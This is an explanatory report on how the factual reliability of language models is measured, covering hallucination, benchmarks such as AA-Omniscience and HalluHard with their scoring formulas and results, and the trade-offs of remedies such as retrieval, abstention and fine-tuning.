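# Measuring how factually reliable a language model is, and choosing a remedy for its hallucinations

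## What it means for a model to be factually reliable, and the remedies when it is not

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. Its factual reliability is how often it answers factual questions correctly, how often it answers them incorrectly, and how often it declines to answer. A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that the model presents as fact. Developers can reduce hallucinations in several ways, such as running a search before the model answers or checking the answer afterward. Every remedy has drawbacks, so it matters how reliable the model is on its own.

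In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model of the time, for the birthday of the paper's first author, Adam Tauman Kalai, and told it to answer only if it knew. Over three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in autumn. Another model that lacked this information could have replied that it did not know. A test that counts only correct answers would give both models zero on this question, and over many questions it would favour the model that guesses, because some guesses are right. The two replies are very different for the person asking, though, because a wrong date looks exactly like a right one.

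### What a model has in memory

A language model stores facts in its parameters, or weights, rather than in a separate file. These are billions of numbers that training adjusts until the model predicts its training text well. A model answers closed-book when it relies on its parameters alone, without documents or search. *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026) notes that knowledge stored this way is expensive to update and that answers are hard to trace back to a source.

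A model can also store only a limited amount of information. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) estimated the capacity of GPT-style models at about 3.6 bits per parameter, based on training hundreds of small ones. At that rate, a model with a billion parameters can store about 450 megabytes. Which facts a model learns depends heavily on repetition. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) followed the open model OLMo through six stages of its training and found that the more often a fact appeared in the training text, the more likely the model was to recall it. Kalai and colleagues derive a rough lower bound on how often a model invents answers about facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a model that has only been pretrained should invent answers for at least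 a fifth of the birthdays.

The largest models now have more trouble recalling rare facts than storing them, at least for facts in Wikipedia. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 2,150 Wikipedia facts in two ways. A fact counted as stored if the model could supply it when shown the passage that leads up to it. It counted as known only if the model also answered four questions about it, in different wordings and in both directions (where Oasis played their first gig, and which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk). GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts, but without reasoning first they failed to recall between a quarter and a third. With reasoning, the failures fell to 11–12%. Rarity hurt recall far more than storage. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least-visited pages, but could directly recall only 63.3%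 of those. Wikipedia is unusually well covered in training text, so models may well be worse at both storing and recalling facts from a parts catalogue or a local archive.

A model's knowledge of recent facts is patchy for a related reason. Its training text ends at a cutoff date, but that date is a poor guide to what the training covered. *LLMLagBench* (2025) found that several models have more than one partial cutoff, and that models sometimes state a cutoff that does not match their behaviour. Coverage also declines before the cutoff. In *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026) wrote 721 multiple-choice questions from revised clinical guidelines. Accuracy declined steadily for newer guidelines, probably because other texts had not yet cited them as often, and there was no sharp drop at the cutoff.

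If a private fact, such as the terms of a customer's contract or last week's stock count, was not in the training text, a bigger model will not contain it either.

### Knowing much, rarely being wrong, and knowing when one does not know

A single score tends not to distinguish between these three properties. Accuracy, the share of all questions that a model answers correctly, measures how much it knows. Attempted accuracy, the share correct among the questions it tried to answer, indicates how far a user can trust the answers the model gives.

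A model's accuracy, the share of all questions it answers correctly, can differ greatly from its attempted accuracy, the share of its attempted answers that are correct. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a web article that accompanied the paper by Kalai and colleagues, compares two of the company's 2025 models on a set of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, was right on 24% and wrong on 75%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini was right on 22%, wrong on 26%, and declined the rest. Attempted accuracy was therefore about 24% for o4-mini and 46% for gpt-5-thinking-mini. Choosing by accuracy alone would favor o4-mini, which gave nearly three times as many wrong answers.

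The third property, that a model declines the questions it would have got wrong, matters because a model can avoid errors by declining everything. A high refusal rate does not show that a model has this property. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) found that Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, declined 83% of questions about the contents of Wikipedia and was still wrong on 48% of those it answered. To judge whether it declined the right questions, one would have to make it answer them too.

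Progress on the three has been uneven. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) argues that most gains in closed-book accuracy came from models learning more facts, and that models may lack the information to separate their true answers from their false ones. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) attributes more of the problem to control. It found internal signals in ten small open models that a question was unanswerable, yet on average the models still leaned towards answering 27% of such questions. The two papers may disagree partly because the second used questions with no definite answer or with a supporting document missing, and those may be easier for a model to detect than an obscure fact it has slightly wrong.

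### The vocabulary

Intrinsic factual reliability is how often a model answers correctly, answers wrongly or declines to answer when working closed-book, without tools or documents. In the literature, however, an "intrinsic hallucination" usually means a contradiction of text that the user supplied, such as a summary that changes somebody's name. Kalai and colleagues give the example of asking how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK. DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, even though the word was in the prompt. A model can make this kind of mistake even if it has an excellent memory for facts.

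Bang and colleagues keep that meaning and define extrinsic hallucination as output that is inconsistent with the training data and that the prompt can neither support nor refute. They separate both kinds of hallucination from factuality, which is correctness measured against the outside world. Under these definitions, a model that faithfully repeats what it learned is not hallucinating, even if the facts have since changed. *Siren's Song in the AI Ocean*, a survey by Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), instead divides hallucinations into input-conflicting, context-conflicting (the model contradicts its own earlier output) and fact-conflicting, and counts anything false or unverifiable as fact-conflicting. The table applies both schemes to examples from *HalluLens*.

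| What the model does | Bang and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Trained up to September 2023 and asked after the Paris Games, names Tokyo as the latest Summer Olympics | Factual error, no hallucination | Fact-conflicting |
| Says the latest Summer Olympics took place in Cape Town | Extrinsic hallucination | Fact-conflicting |
| Describes Storyhouse, a Hong Kong bookshop that does not exist | Extrinsic hallucination | Fact-conflicting |
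| Given a document that places the 2024 Games on Mars, and asked what the document says, answers Paris | Intrinsic hallucination, though true | Input-conflicting |

For someone who needs the right answer, Tokyo is as wrong as Cape Town, so the broad sense of hallucination is more practical, and this report uses it from here on. The narrower distinction is still useful because the two errors have different remedies. Bang and colleagues point out that abstaining when unsure prevents invented content but adds no knowledge, whereas retrieval can supply the missing fact.

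A confidence check won't reliably catch an outdated answer either. In *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026) tried to pick out facts that had changed since a model's cutoff, such as who coaches Paris Saint-Germain. In six older open models, existing methods based on correctness, uncertainty and consistency scored between 0.49 and 0.56, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

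### The remedies

A retrieval system fetches documents or web pages that seem relevant to the question and adds them to the prompt before the model answers. This is the most direct way to supply recent or private facts, since someone can update the documents without changing the model.

In post-hoc correction, a checker looks for evidence on each claim in a finished answer (a single statement that can be verified separately) and revises the claims that fail. *Cross-platform epistemic verification for improving factual reliability in AI-generated news summarization* (2026) describes an early example, RARR, which makes the smallest edits it can and works even on models whose weights are closed. The same paper warns that a model checking its own work may repeat its original mistake. A checker may also damage a sound answer, and *FactCorrector* (2026) tests for this by running its corrector on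 answers already known to be true.

Abstention means declining to answer or replying "I don't know". A developer can instruct the model to abstain, or can compute a confidence signal for each answer and withhold answers with low confidence. Filtering this way also withholds some correct answers. In a simulation by Yona and colleagues, with a signal of typical quality, cutting the error rate from 25% to 5% meant withholding 52% of the correct answers. They prefer that models give doubtful answers and mark them as doubtful.

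A different model may know more or guess less. In *When Retrieval Doesn't Help*, Nourbakhsh, Slavin and colleagues (2026) tested five open models from 2024 on biomedical questions and concluded that the choice of model mattered far more than the choice of documents or search method. Their multiple-choice results support this. Without retrieval, Mistral 7B averaged 75.7% and Llama 3.1 70B averaged 86.4%, while retrieval raised the Llama model's average by at most half a point. Their open-ended results are less clear, because the five models' average scores differ by little more than a point, and retrieval changed the scores by about as much.

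Further training changes the model itself. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) rewarded Qwen3-8B, a small open model, only when retrieved documents contradicted nothing in its response. Its rate of wrong answers to short questions fell from 60.6% to 27.6%, largely because it declined more often. Using training to add facts is riskier. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) reports experiments in which a model that learned new facts lost about 15 percentage points of accuracy on facts it had known before. The loss did not occur when the new facts were left out.

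### The decision

Someone who runs a question-answering system has to decide whether to add retrieval, correct finished answers, have the model abstain, train it further (which requires access to its weights), switch to another model, or leave things as they are. Every remedy takes time and money and can spoil answers that were correct, so its value depends on how often the model errs without it.

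Pandey (2026), in *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?*, writes this down for retrieval, and the same sum works for any remedy that changes answers. Let *u* be the share of questions that the model does not answer correctly on its own, *g* the fraction of those that the remedy puts right, and *l* the fraction of the originally correct answers that it spoils. The change in accuracy is then

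$$\Delta = u \cdot g - (1-u) \cdot l$$

In Pandey's test of a model with 7 billion parameters, *u* was 0.815, *g* was 0.08 and *l* was 0.512, for a net loss of about 3 points. These figures come from a small model searching a sample of about 2% of Wikipedia, so they should not be applied to a current system with a good search engine, although the formula can be.

Suppose a remedy repairs a share *g* of a model's failures and spoils a share *l* of its correct answers. If *g* is 60% and *l* is 5%, the remedy adds 27.5 percentage points of accuracy to a model that fails half the time, but subtracts 1.75 points from one that fails on 5% of questions. It breaks even at a failure rate of *l*/(*g* + *l*), which is just under 8% in this example, not counting the cost of the searches.

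In practice *g* and *l* also vary between models, so they must be measured too. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) gave models web search results while they looked for hallucinations in text and corrected them. Search helped weaker models more than strong ones, which improved only marginally, but a weaker model with search could still do worse than the best models without it. The formula predicts this pattern, though the task was checking text, which is not quite the same as answering questions.

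The formula counts refusals and wrong answers equally as failures, so the score doesn't change when a remedy replaces "I don't know" with a confident falsehood. This hardly matters for a pub quiz, but for drug doses it may matter more than everything else in the formula. Wrong answers and refusals should be counted separately from the start in such cases.

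## Measuring short answers given from memory

A tester needs questions with short, undisputed answers to count right answers, wrong answers and refusals separately. The tester asks each question closed-book, compares the reply with a reference answer, and adds up the results. The published scores are easy to misread, especially the one called the hallucination rate.

A closed-book test is worth running even on a system that will have web search, because what a model knows affects what it searches for. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) gives the example of a question about "MCP". A model that knows the abbreviation will search for Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools, while one that doesn't may search for "Multi Client Persistence" and find nothing useful.

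### How a test runs

Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, launched AA-Omniscience in November 2025 and still updates it. The original version, described in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six domains: business; law; health; software engineering; the humanities and social sciences; and science, engineering and mathematics.

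OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote the questions from sources such as official documentation, then filtered and revised them, and people reviewed the results. One draft question asked which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law. Many answers would be correct, so the revised question asks for the Privy Council case decided in 2020. Another draft asked when the Python 3.13 documentation was last modified. The filter removed it because the answer depends on one web page rather than on knowledge of Python.

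The team also tried the questions on models from several laboratories and kept a set that was hard for them, so the scores are a poor guide to error rates in ordinary use. They are also a poor guide to reliability on recent facts, because fewer than 2% of the original questions concern information first available in 2025. All the questions are in English, and many of the sources are from the US and UK. Jackson and colleagues add that GPT-5's wording might suit other GPT-5 models.

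The model receives each question with a short instruction to give only the answer, or to make clear that it does not know or needs more context or tools, because "it is better that you say this than get the wrong answer". The results depend partly on this instruction. If the model were told to give its best guess every time, it would probably get more questions right and many more wrong. Someone whose system uses a different prompt should expect a different balance of errors and refusals.

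A second model, the grader, compares the reply with the reference answer and chooses one of four grades. For example, one question asks for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The answer "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct because it is accurate but not detailed enough, and "28.0" is incorrect. If the model being tested replies that it isn't certain without checking a table, the grade is "not attempted".

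The grader's instructions count some hedged answers as not attempted, even when they include the correct one. Suppose a model says it does not know who proposed the "fake barns" thought experiment in philosophy, but that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. Ginet is correct, but the model gets no credit. The same would happen to a model that offers doubtful answers and marks them as doubtful, as Yona and colleagues recommend. Version numbers must also match exactly, so "1.5" is wrong where the reference is "1.5.0".

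The grader's instructions are somewhat inconsistent about other numbers. One passage accepts 100.2 million where the reference is 100 million, but a later example gives only a partial grade to 28.1 million where the reference is 28 million. Another example accepts 1.75 metres for a man whose height is 1.73 metres. The same grader scores every model, so this probably has little effect on the ranking, but anyone who reuses the prompt should correct those lines first.

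Jackson and colleagues chose Gemini 2.5 Flash as the grader because it agreed with human graders more often than three alternatives did. Artificial Analysis has since replaced it twice, most recently with GPT-5.6 Luna in August 2026. A stricter or more lenient grader can change a model's score even when the model's answers stay the same, so a careful comparison over time requires the same grader throughout.

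Each model answers the full set only once. Jackson and colleagues justify this with ten repeated runs on a sample of models, in which the overall score had a standard deviation below 0.005. The scale is presumably −1 to 1, where 0.005 is half a point out of 100.

### The three scores

Let *c* be the number of correct answers, *p* the number of partially correct ones, *i* the number of incorrect ones, and *a* the number of questions the model declined. The benchmark's main score, originally the Omniscience Index and now the Net Score, is

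$$\text{Index} = 100 \cdot \frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a}$$

It runs from −100 to 100. A model scores zero if it gives as many incorrect answers as correct ones. The other two scores are

$$\text{Accuracy} = \frac{c}{c+p+i+a} \qquad\qquad \text{Hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p+i+a}$$

The hallucination rate measures how often the model gave a wrong answer, rather than declining or answering partially, on the questions it did not get right. Because the denominator excludes correct answers, the rate does not measure how often the model is wrong overall or how often the answers it gives are wrong.

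Those two quantities follow from the published scores. If *A* is the accuracy and *H* the hallucination rate, both as fractions, the share of all questions that the model answers wrongly is

$$W = H(1-A)$$

The index is then 100(*A* − *W*). Leaving aside partial answers, the share of the model's answers that are wrong is *W*/(*A* + *W*). The table applies these formulas to four models from the 2025 launch. The first two columns of figures come from Jackson and colleagues and from Artificial Analysis, and the last two are calculated from the first two.

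| Model, November 2025 | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong, of all questions | Wrong, of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 48% | 31% | 46% |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39% | 50% |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 81% | 49% | 56% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 22% | 58% |

Claude 4.5 Haiku had by far the lowest hallucination rate of the four models, but more than half of the answers it gave were wrong. It could not answer 84% of the questions. It declined most of those but guessed on about a quarter, and these wrong guesses outnumbered its correct answers. For a user who sees only the answers, it was about as unreliable as GPT-5, whose hallucination rate was three times as high.

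GPT-5 answered more questions correctly than Claude 4.1 Opus, but when Claude gave an answer, it was more likely to be right. Claude had the highest score on the index, 4.8, and only three of the 36 models scored above zero.

The index also implies when a model should guess. If the model has a probability *q* of being right, a guess adds *q* − (1 − *q*) to its expected total, which is positive only when *q* is above one half. Jackson and colleagues consider halving the penalty for a wrong answer, which would lower this threshold to one third.

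A model that declined every question would score zero. In 2025 that score would have placed it fourth, ahead of most of the field, even though the model would be useless. No model did this, and the highest refusal rate was 58%. Making the penalty for a wrong answer equal to the credit for a right one is a convention, and some services would want a heavier penalty.

### Standings in December 2026

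Artificial Analysis replaced the original questions with version 1.1 in October 2026. The new version has 3,000 questions, down from 6,000, and still covers 42 topics. The company removed questions that had become so easy that they no longer separated models, along with the 600 it had published from the first version. It added new questions and corrected ambiguous or faulty ones. Most models score lower on the new set because it is harder, so a drop between versions does not mean a model has become worse.

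Some of the questions in version 1.1 are public, so developers could train on them. There was little sign of this at launch. According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, scores on the public and private questions differed by an average of 0.2 points across 86 models, with a correlation of 0.991. The comparison will need to be repeated for newer models, which could have seen the public questions in training.

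As of December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, at its "Max" effort setting, has the highest accuracy (79%) and the highest Net Score (67). Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, at medium effort, has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. Gemini 4 Argon's rate also rounds to 4%.

Subtracting Fable's Net Score from its accuracy gives the share of questions it answers wrongly, 79 − 67 = 12%. It declined or only partially answered the 9% that were neither right nor wrong. Its hallucination rate is 12/(12 + 9), or about 57%. Both published figures are rounded, so the true rate could be between about 51% and 63%. About 13% of the answers it gives are wrong. When Fable does not get a question right, it usually gives a false answer, but there are relatively few such questions.

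Carbon's share of wrong answers depends on its accuracy, which two published facts place between 45% and about 66%. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, describes Carbon's rate as the lowest among models that answer at least 45% of the questions correctly, so its accuracy must be at least 45%. Carbon also does not have one of the three highest Net Scores, the lowest of which is 64. With a hallucination rate of 4.2%, an accuracy above about 66% would have put it among them.

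At an accuracy of 45%, Carbon answers 2.3% of all questions wrongly (0.042 × 55). At 66%, it answers 1.4% wrongly. Between 2% and 5% of the answers it gives are therefore wrong. The table shows what a user could expect from 1,000 questions of this difficulty.

| Per 1,000 questions | Correct | Wrong | Declined or partial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Max) | 790 | 120 | 90 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Medium) | 450–660 | 14–23 | 330–530 |

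Fable gives at least 130 more correct answers, and Carbon gives about 100 fewer wrong ones. Fable is the better choice if somebody will check the answers or if a wrong one would do little harm. Carbon is better if users will act on whatever they read and can go elsewhere when it declines to answer. On these figures, Carbon becomes the better choice once a wrong answer does somewhere between 1.2 and 3.5 times as much harm as a correct answer does good. In late October, Google was still offering Carbon only to selected users.

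Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, a weighted average of nine benchmarks, combines accuracy and hallucination differently from the Net Score. It gives accuracy a weight of 10% and the non-hallucination rate (one minus the hallucination rate) 5%. With these weights, Fable averages about 67% across the two. A model with Carbon's hallucination rate would beat that with an accuracy of only 53%, although its Net Score would be about 51, compared with Fable's 67. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported on 28 October that Carbon, at high effort, led the AA-Omniscience benchmarks then in the Index. Anyone who reads that a model "leads AA-Omniscience" should check which score the claim refers to.

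Small differences between the top scores deserve little weight. Fable's two next-highest effort settings have Net Scores of 65 and 64. On a 3,000-question test, a score like Fable's has a standard error of about 1.2 points from the chance selection of questions. The three settings answer the same questions, so comparisons between them are somewhat more precise than that figure suggests, but these differences alone are too small to justify choosing one setting over another.

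### Misreading the hallucination rate

The description of Voss's article says Carbon "hallucinates 4.2% of the time". If Carbon's accuracy is near 50%, this happens to be roughly the share of its answers that are wrong. But reading Fable's score the same way would suggest that most of its answers are wrong, when about 87% are right.

A DeepLearning.AI article, *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, mistakenly defines the hallucination rate as wrong answers divided by all answers. It reports an accuracy of 54% and a hallucination rate of 88% for Gemini 3 Pro Preview, but no model can be right on 54% of questions and wrong on 88% of them. The correct denominator is the questions the model did not answer correctly. The model was therefore wrong on 88% of the remaining 46%, or about 40% of all questions, which fits the reported index of 13.

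The other common mistake is to treat a low rate as evidence of knowledge. In December 2026, LFM3-1.7B, a model with about 1.7 billion parameters, had the third-lowest hallucination rate, at 8%. An even smaller model, MiniCPM5-1B, ranked first with 1% on an earlier Artificial Analysis list for the original version. Models of this size can't store many specialist facts, so they most likely reach such rates by declining to answer nearly every question. If LFM3-1.7B answered 5% of the questions correctly, its 8% rate would mean that it answered 7.6% wrongly, so most of its answers would be false.

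The hallucination rate is useful alongside accuracy because it can reveal a change in behaviour that accuracy misses. Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview and its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, had almost the same accuracy on the original version, 56% and 55%, but their index scores were 16 and 33, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*. The share of all questions answered wrongly therefore fell from about 40% to about 22% without any visible gain in knowledge, and the hallucination rate fell from about 91% to 49%.

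(The index for the older model is 16 here and 13 in the DeepLearning.AI article. A change of grader may explain the difference, which gives some idea of how precisely to read these scores.)

### Other short-answer tests

SimpleQA, which Wei and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2024, established much of this format. It has 4,326 short factual questions, each with a single answer that should not change over time, and its grader marks replies as correct, incorrect or not attempted. It reports accuracy and attempted accuracy, and combines them in an F-score, their harmonic mean. With *N* questions in total, this simplifies to

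$$F = \frac{2c}{N + c + i}$$

The F-score penalises wrong answers less than the AA-Omniscience index does. If a guess has probability *q* of being right, it adds 2*q* to the expected numerator and 1 to the denominator, so it raises the score whenever *q* is greater than *F*/2. For a model with an F-score of 0.6, guessing helps when the guess has more than a 30% chance of being right, whereas on the index the chance must be more than 50%. Tuning a model to the F-score would therefore lead to a different amount of guessing than tuning it to the index. Wei and colleagues also suggested giving one point for a correct answer, none for a refusal and a penalty for a wrong answer, which is the scheme Jackson and colleagues adopted.

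SimpleQA's faults mattered more as models improved. If a reference answer is wrong, a model loses a point for answering correctly, and a few such errors can hide the differences between models that get most questions right. In 2025, Haas, Yona and colleagues at Google released SimpleQA Verified, a cleaned set of 1,000 questions. They removed duplicates and near-duplicates, balanced the topics, and checked reference answers against sources that disagreed. They also gave numerical answers an acceptable range and revised the grader's instructions. Scores on the two benchmarks are therefore not comparable, even though the questions come from the same collection.

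FACTS Parametric, which Google DeepMind released in December 2025, is the closed-book part of a suite of factuality tests. "Parametric" refers to knowledge stored in a model's parameters. The questions resemble trivia and have answers in Wikipedia, while those in AA-Omniscience concern specialist fields such as tax or software libraries. A companion test, FACTS Search, lets the model use a search tool.

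On FACTS Parametric in 2025, OpenAI's o3 had a higher accuracy than its newer GPT-5, but GPT-5 had a higher attempted accuracy. GPT-5 declined more often, so it missed some correct answers but avoided a larger number of wrong ones. On AA-Omniscience, however, GPT-5 guessed too much compared with Claude 4.1 Opus. How cautious a model looks depends on the prompt and the models it is compared with, so a description such as "GPT-5 is cautious" is not much use without naming the test.

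FACTS Parametric is closer to the questions the public asks a general assistant, and AA-Omniscience is closer to those a professional asks. SimpleQA Verified is useful for comparing a new model with older ones, provided that all of them were tested with the same question set and grader. None of these tests covers a company's private facts.

### Capability, size and subject

In 2025 the most capable model was often not the most reliable. Jackson and colleagues compared their AA-Omniscience index with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which then combined ten other benchmarks in areas such as coding, mathematics and science. MiniMax M2 and gpt-oss-120b did well on general capability but poorly on AA-Omniscience, because they guessed so often. Llama 3.1 405B, a 2024 model from Meta that was already behind on most tasks, did better on AA-Omniscience than the more capable Kimi K2 Thinking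 and Grok 4 Fast.

Repeating that comparison with current scores would be less informative because the Intelligence Index has included AA-Omniscience since January 2026 and now gives it a weight of 15%. Cutting a model's hallucination rate from 50% to 5%, with no other change, would raise its Intelligence Index score by 2.25 points. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributes that model's rise partly to fewer hallucinations. The top models have clearly become more capable and more reliable over the year, but this does not show that one can predict the other when choosing between two models of similar capability.

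Among models with published weights, Jackson and colleagues found that larger ones were more accurate but did not consistently have lower hallucination rates. The higher accuracy is expected if storage capacity grows with the number of parameters. Some small models, including NVIDIA's Nemotron Nano 9B V2, scored better on the index than others of equal or greater size. Training probably explains much of this, since developers can teach a small model to decline questions as well as a large one.

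Extra knowledge reduces errors indirectly, because the model has fewer questions to guess at, even if it guesses just as readily when it doesn't know the answer. By the formula *W* = *H*(1 − *A*), a model with a hallucination rate of 50% is wrong on 30% of questions if its accuracy is 40%, and on 20% if its accuracy is 60%. A larger model can therefore be worth paying for even if its hallucination rate is no better. Jackson and colleagues also found that models with a higher index tended to cost more to run, with exceptions such as Claude 4.5 Haiku, which scored higher than GPT-5 (high) at a much lower cost.

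They suggest that models that know little but are suitably cautious may work well in systems with search, because a refusal can trigger a search. This is plausible, but a closed-book test can't confirm it. Haiku still answered 22% of the questions wrongly, and a system that searched only after a refusal would have corrected none of those errors.

The best model also varied by subject. At the 2025 launch, Claude 4.1 Opus led in law, software engineering, and the humanities and social sciences. GPT-5.1 led in business, and Grok 4 led in health and in science, engineering and mathematics. A hospital that chose the overall leader would therefore have missed the model that did best on health questions. Grok 4 Fast was sixteenth overall but seventh in science, engineering and mathematics. Newer models have since overtaken all of these.

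Subject scores are less precise than overall scores because they rest on fewer questions. Version 1.1 averages about 71 questions for each of its 42 topics. For a model that gets half of them right, the standard error of its accuracy on one topic is about 6 percentage points, so two models can easily differ by 10 points through chance. The six broad domains have more questions, so comparisons between models are more reliable there. Jackson and colleagues warn against using their 600 public questions for domain scores. Those questions could still give a rough overall score for a model that Artificial Analysis has not tested, such as one a company has trained further on its own data.

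## Measuring long answers, conversations and repeated questions

A model that does well on short questions may still make many mistakes in an essay or a conversation. A short question calls for one fact, and the model can decline to answer. In a long answer, the model chooses which facts to include, and it may mix facts it reliably gets right with details it gets right only some of the time. In a conversation, its earlier answers, including any mistakes, also become part of the input for the next one. The same model may also answer the same question differently on different days, which can't be detected by using each question only once.

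### Scoring a long answer claim by claim

An essay has no single reference answer, so a tester checks its claims. The usual method has four steps, and language models now normally do the first three.

1. Split the answer into claims small enough to check separately. "Marie Curie, born in Warsaw in 1867, won two Nobel Prizes" contains three: the place, the year and the number of prizes.
2. Look for evidence on each claim, usually by searching the web.
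3. Decide whether the evidence supports the claim.
4. Compute the share of claims that the evidence supports.

If the evidence supports *S* claims and fails to support *U*, this share, the precision, is

$$P = \frac{S}{S+U}$$

Every claim has the same weight, so a wrong drug dose costs the model no more than a wrong middle name.

Precision is the counterpart of attempted accuracy for short answers, and a model can raise it in the same way, by saying less. An answer with three claims, all true, has a precision of 100%. An answer with 40 claims, of which 36 are true, has a precision of 90%, although most readers would learn far more from it. Testers therefore often measure recall as well. One way is to choose a number *K* of true claims that a reader would want, and combine the two:

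$$R = \min\left(\frac{S}{K},\,1\right) \qquad\qquad F = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

With *K* set to 30, the short answer scores 0.18 and the long one 0.95. Choosing *K* means judging what readers want, so someone building a service for two-sentence replies should set it low.

FActScore (Min and colleagues, 2023) was an early test that split long answers into claims and checked each one. In 2024, Wei, Yang and colleagues released LongFact, a test of long answers, with an automatic checker called SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator). According to *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026), SAFE has a model write a Google query for each claim, look at the results, and use them to write the next query. After five searches, the model decides whether the results support the claim.

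SAFE checks claims against the snippets that a search engine shows, not the full pages. This is usually enough for facts that an encyclopedia would contain, but it can fail on technical ones. In one case, an answer cited a review article for the claim that leptoquarks, a type of hypothetical particle, could contribute to a rare particle decay. SAFE rejected the claim because the snippets showed only a general review of the subject. A checker that opened the article found the passage supporting the claim. An ambiguous phrase in a snippet can also seem to confirm a false claim.

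### HalluHard

Fan and colleagues built HalluHard to test long answers on harder subjects, using a checker that reads the sources. It has 950 opening questions: 250 each on legal cases, scientific research and medical guidelines, and 200 on coding. Most of the legal questions come from an earlier study of legal research tools. For research and medicine, GPT-5-mini wrote questions from the abstracts of scientific papers and from published guidelines. Half the papers have more than 1,000 citations and half have between 5 and 30. All appeared by the end of 2023, so the models could have seen them in training.

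After the model answers the opening question, a second model plays the user and asks two follow-ups, one at a time, for a total of three turns. Every question comes with an instruction to support factual claims with citations in the text. A model without web search has to produce these citations from memory, which is often harder than stating the facts.

In law, research and medicine, the judge samples up to five cited claims from each response. It searches for evidence in up to five rounds, opens web pages and PDFs, and selects about 1,500 words of the most relevant text. It then checks whether the source exists as cited and whether it supports everything the answer attributes to it. If either check fails, the claim counts as a hallucination.

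The second check catches errors that are easy to miss, such as an answer that cites the real SimpleQA paper but describes its questions as covering "time-sensitive knowledge", when their answers are meant not to change over time. Partial support also counts as a failure. The judge does not count a claim as a hallucination if the model says it would need to check the source, or if a technical fault prevents the judge from opening the source.

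Coding answers rarely cite anything, so the judge reviews each response as a whole. It looks for software packages that don't exist, faulty installation commands, and invented functions or arguments, such as `read_jsonl` in the Python library pandas. If it finds even one, it marks the response as hallucinated. The coding figures are therefore shares of responses, while the others are shares of claims, so they can't be compared directly. For example, if every response made five claims, each with an independent 10% chance of being wrong, 41% of responses would contain at least one error.

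To save money, Fan and colleagues used only 100 of the 250 questions in each of the first three fields, which gave at most 1,500 claims per model and field. They used all 200 coding questions.

#### How far to trust the judge

Two postgraduate students independently checked more than 120 claims from ten research answers, which took them about ten hours. They agreed on whether the source existed as cited for 93.5% of claims, and on whether it supported the claim for 92.5%. The judge's verdicts matched the students' consensus on 97.0% of claims for the first check and 87.9% for the second, compared with 94.0% and 81.8% for SAFE. The judge's advantage on the second, harder check therefore amounts to about seven claims.

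In law, a person reviewed 100 of the judge's decisions and agreed with 94% of those about the source and 86% of those about its content. The reviewer already knew the judge's verdicts, which may have raised the agreement. Fan and colleagues report no similar comparison for medicine or coding.

Most disagreements were about how strictly to judge a claim. The judge once rejected a claim about the psychologist Carol Dweck's book on mindset because the claim included sample questions for a physics class that do not appear in the book. Another checker accepted the same claim as a fair paraphrase. Roughly one verdict in eight is open to dispute, so a gap of two or three points between models is weak evidence of a real difference. Anyone who needs the true rate would have to correct for the judge's errors.

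#### Results without web search

The table shows the hallucination rate, in per cent, of every model that worked without web search. These models all date from 2025 and newer ones have overtaken them, so the figures are useful mainly for the patterns they show.

| Model | Law | Research | Medicine | Coding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, thinking | 34 | 75 | 74 | 32 | 54 |
| GPT-5.2 | 46 | 79 | 73 | 37 | 59 |
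| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45 | 84 | 86 | 26 | 60 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46 | 84 | 86 | 32 | 62 |
| GPT-5, thinking | 47 | 87 | 84 | 41 | 65 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 52 | 87 | 86 | 37 | 66 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 52 | 89 | 89 | 48 | 70 |
| GPT-5 | 53 | 91 | 93 | 50 | 72 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 Chat | 56 | 90 | 89 | 68 | 76 |
| GPT-5-mini | 64 | 93 | 93 | 55 | 76 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 Reasoner | 56 | 89 | 88 | 75 | 77 |
| GLM-4.7, thinking | 68 | 91 | 91 | 59 | 77 |
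| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 67 | 93 | 96 | 63 | 80 |
| Kimi K2, thinking | 70 | 94 | 95 | 62 | 80 |
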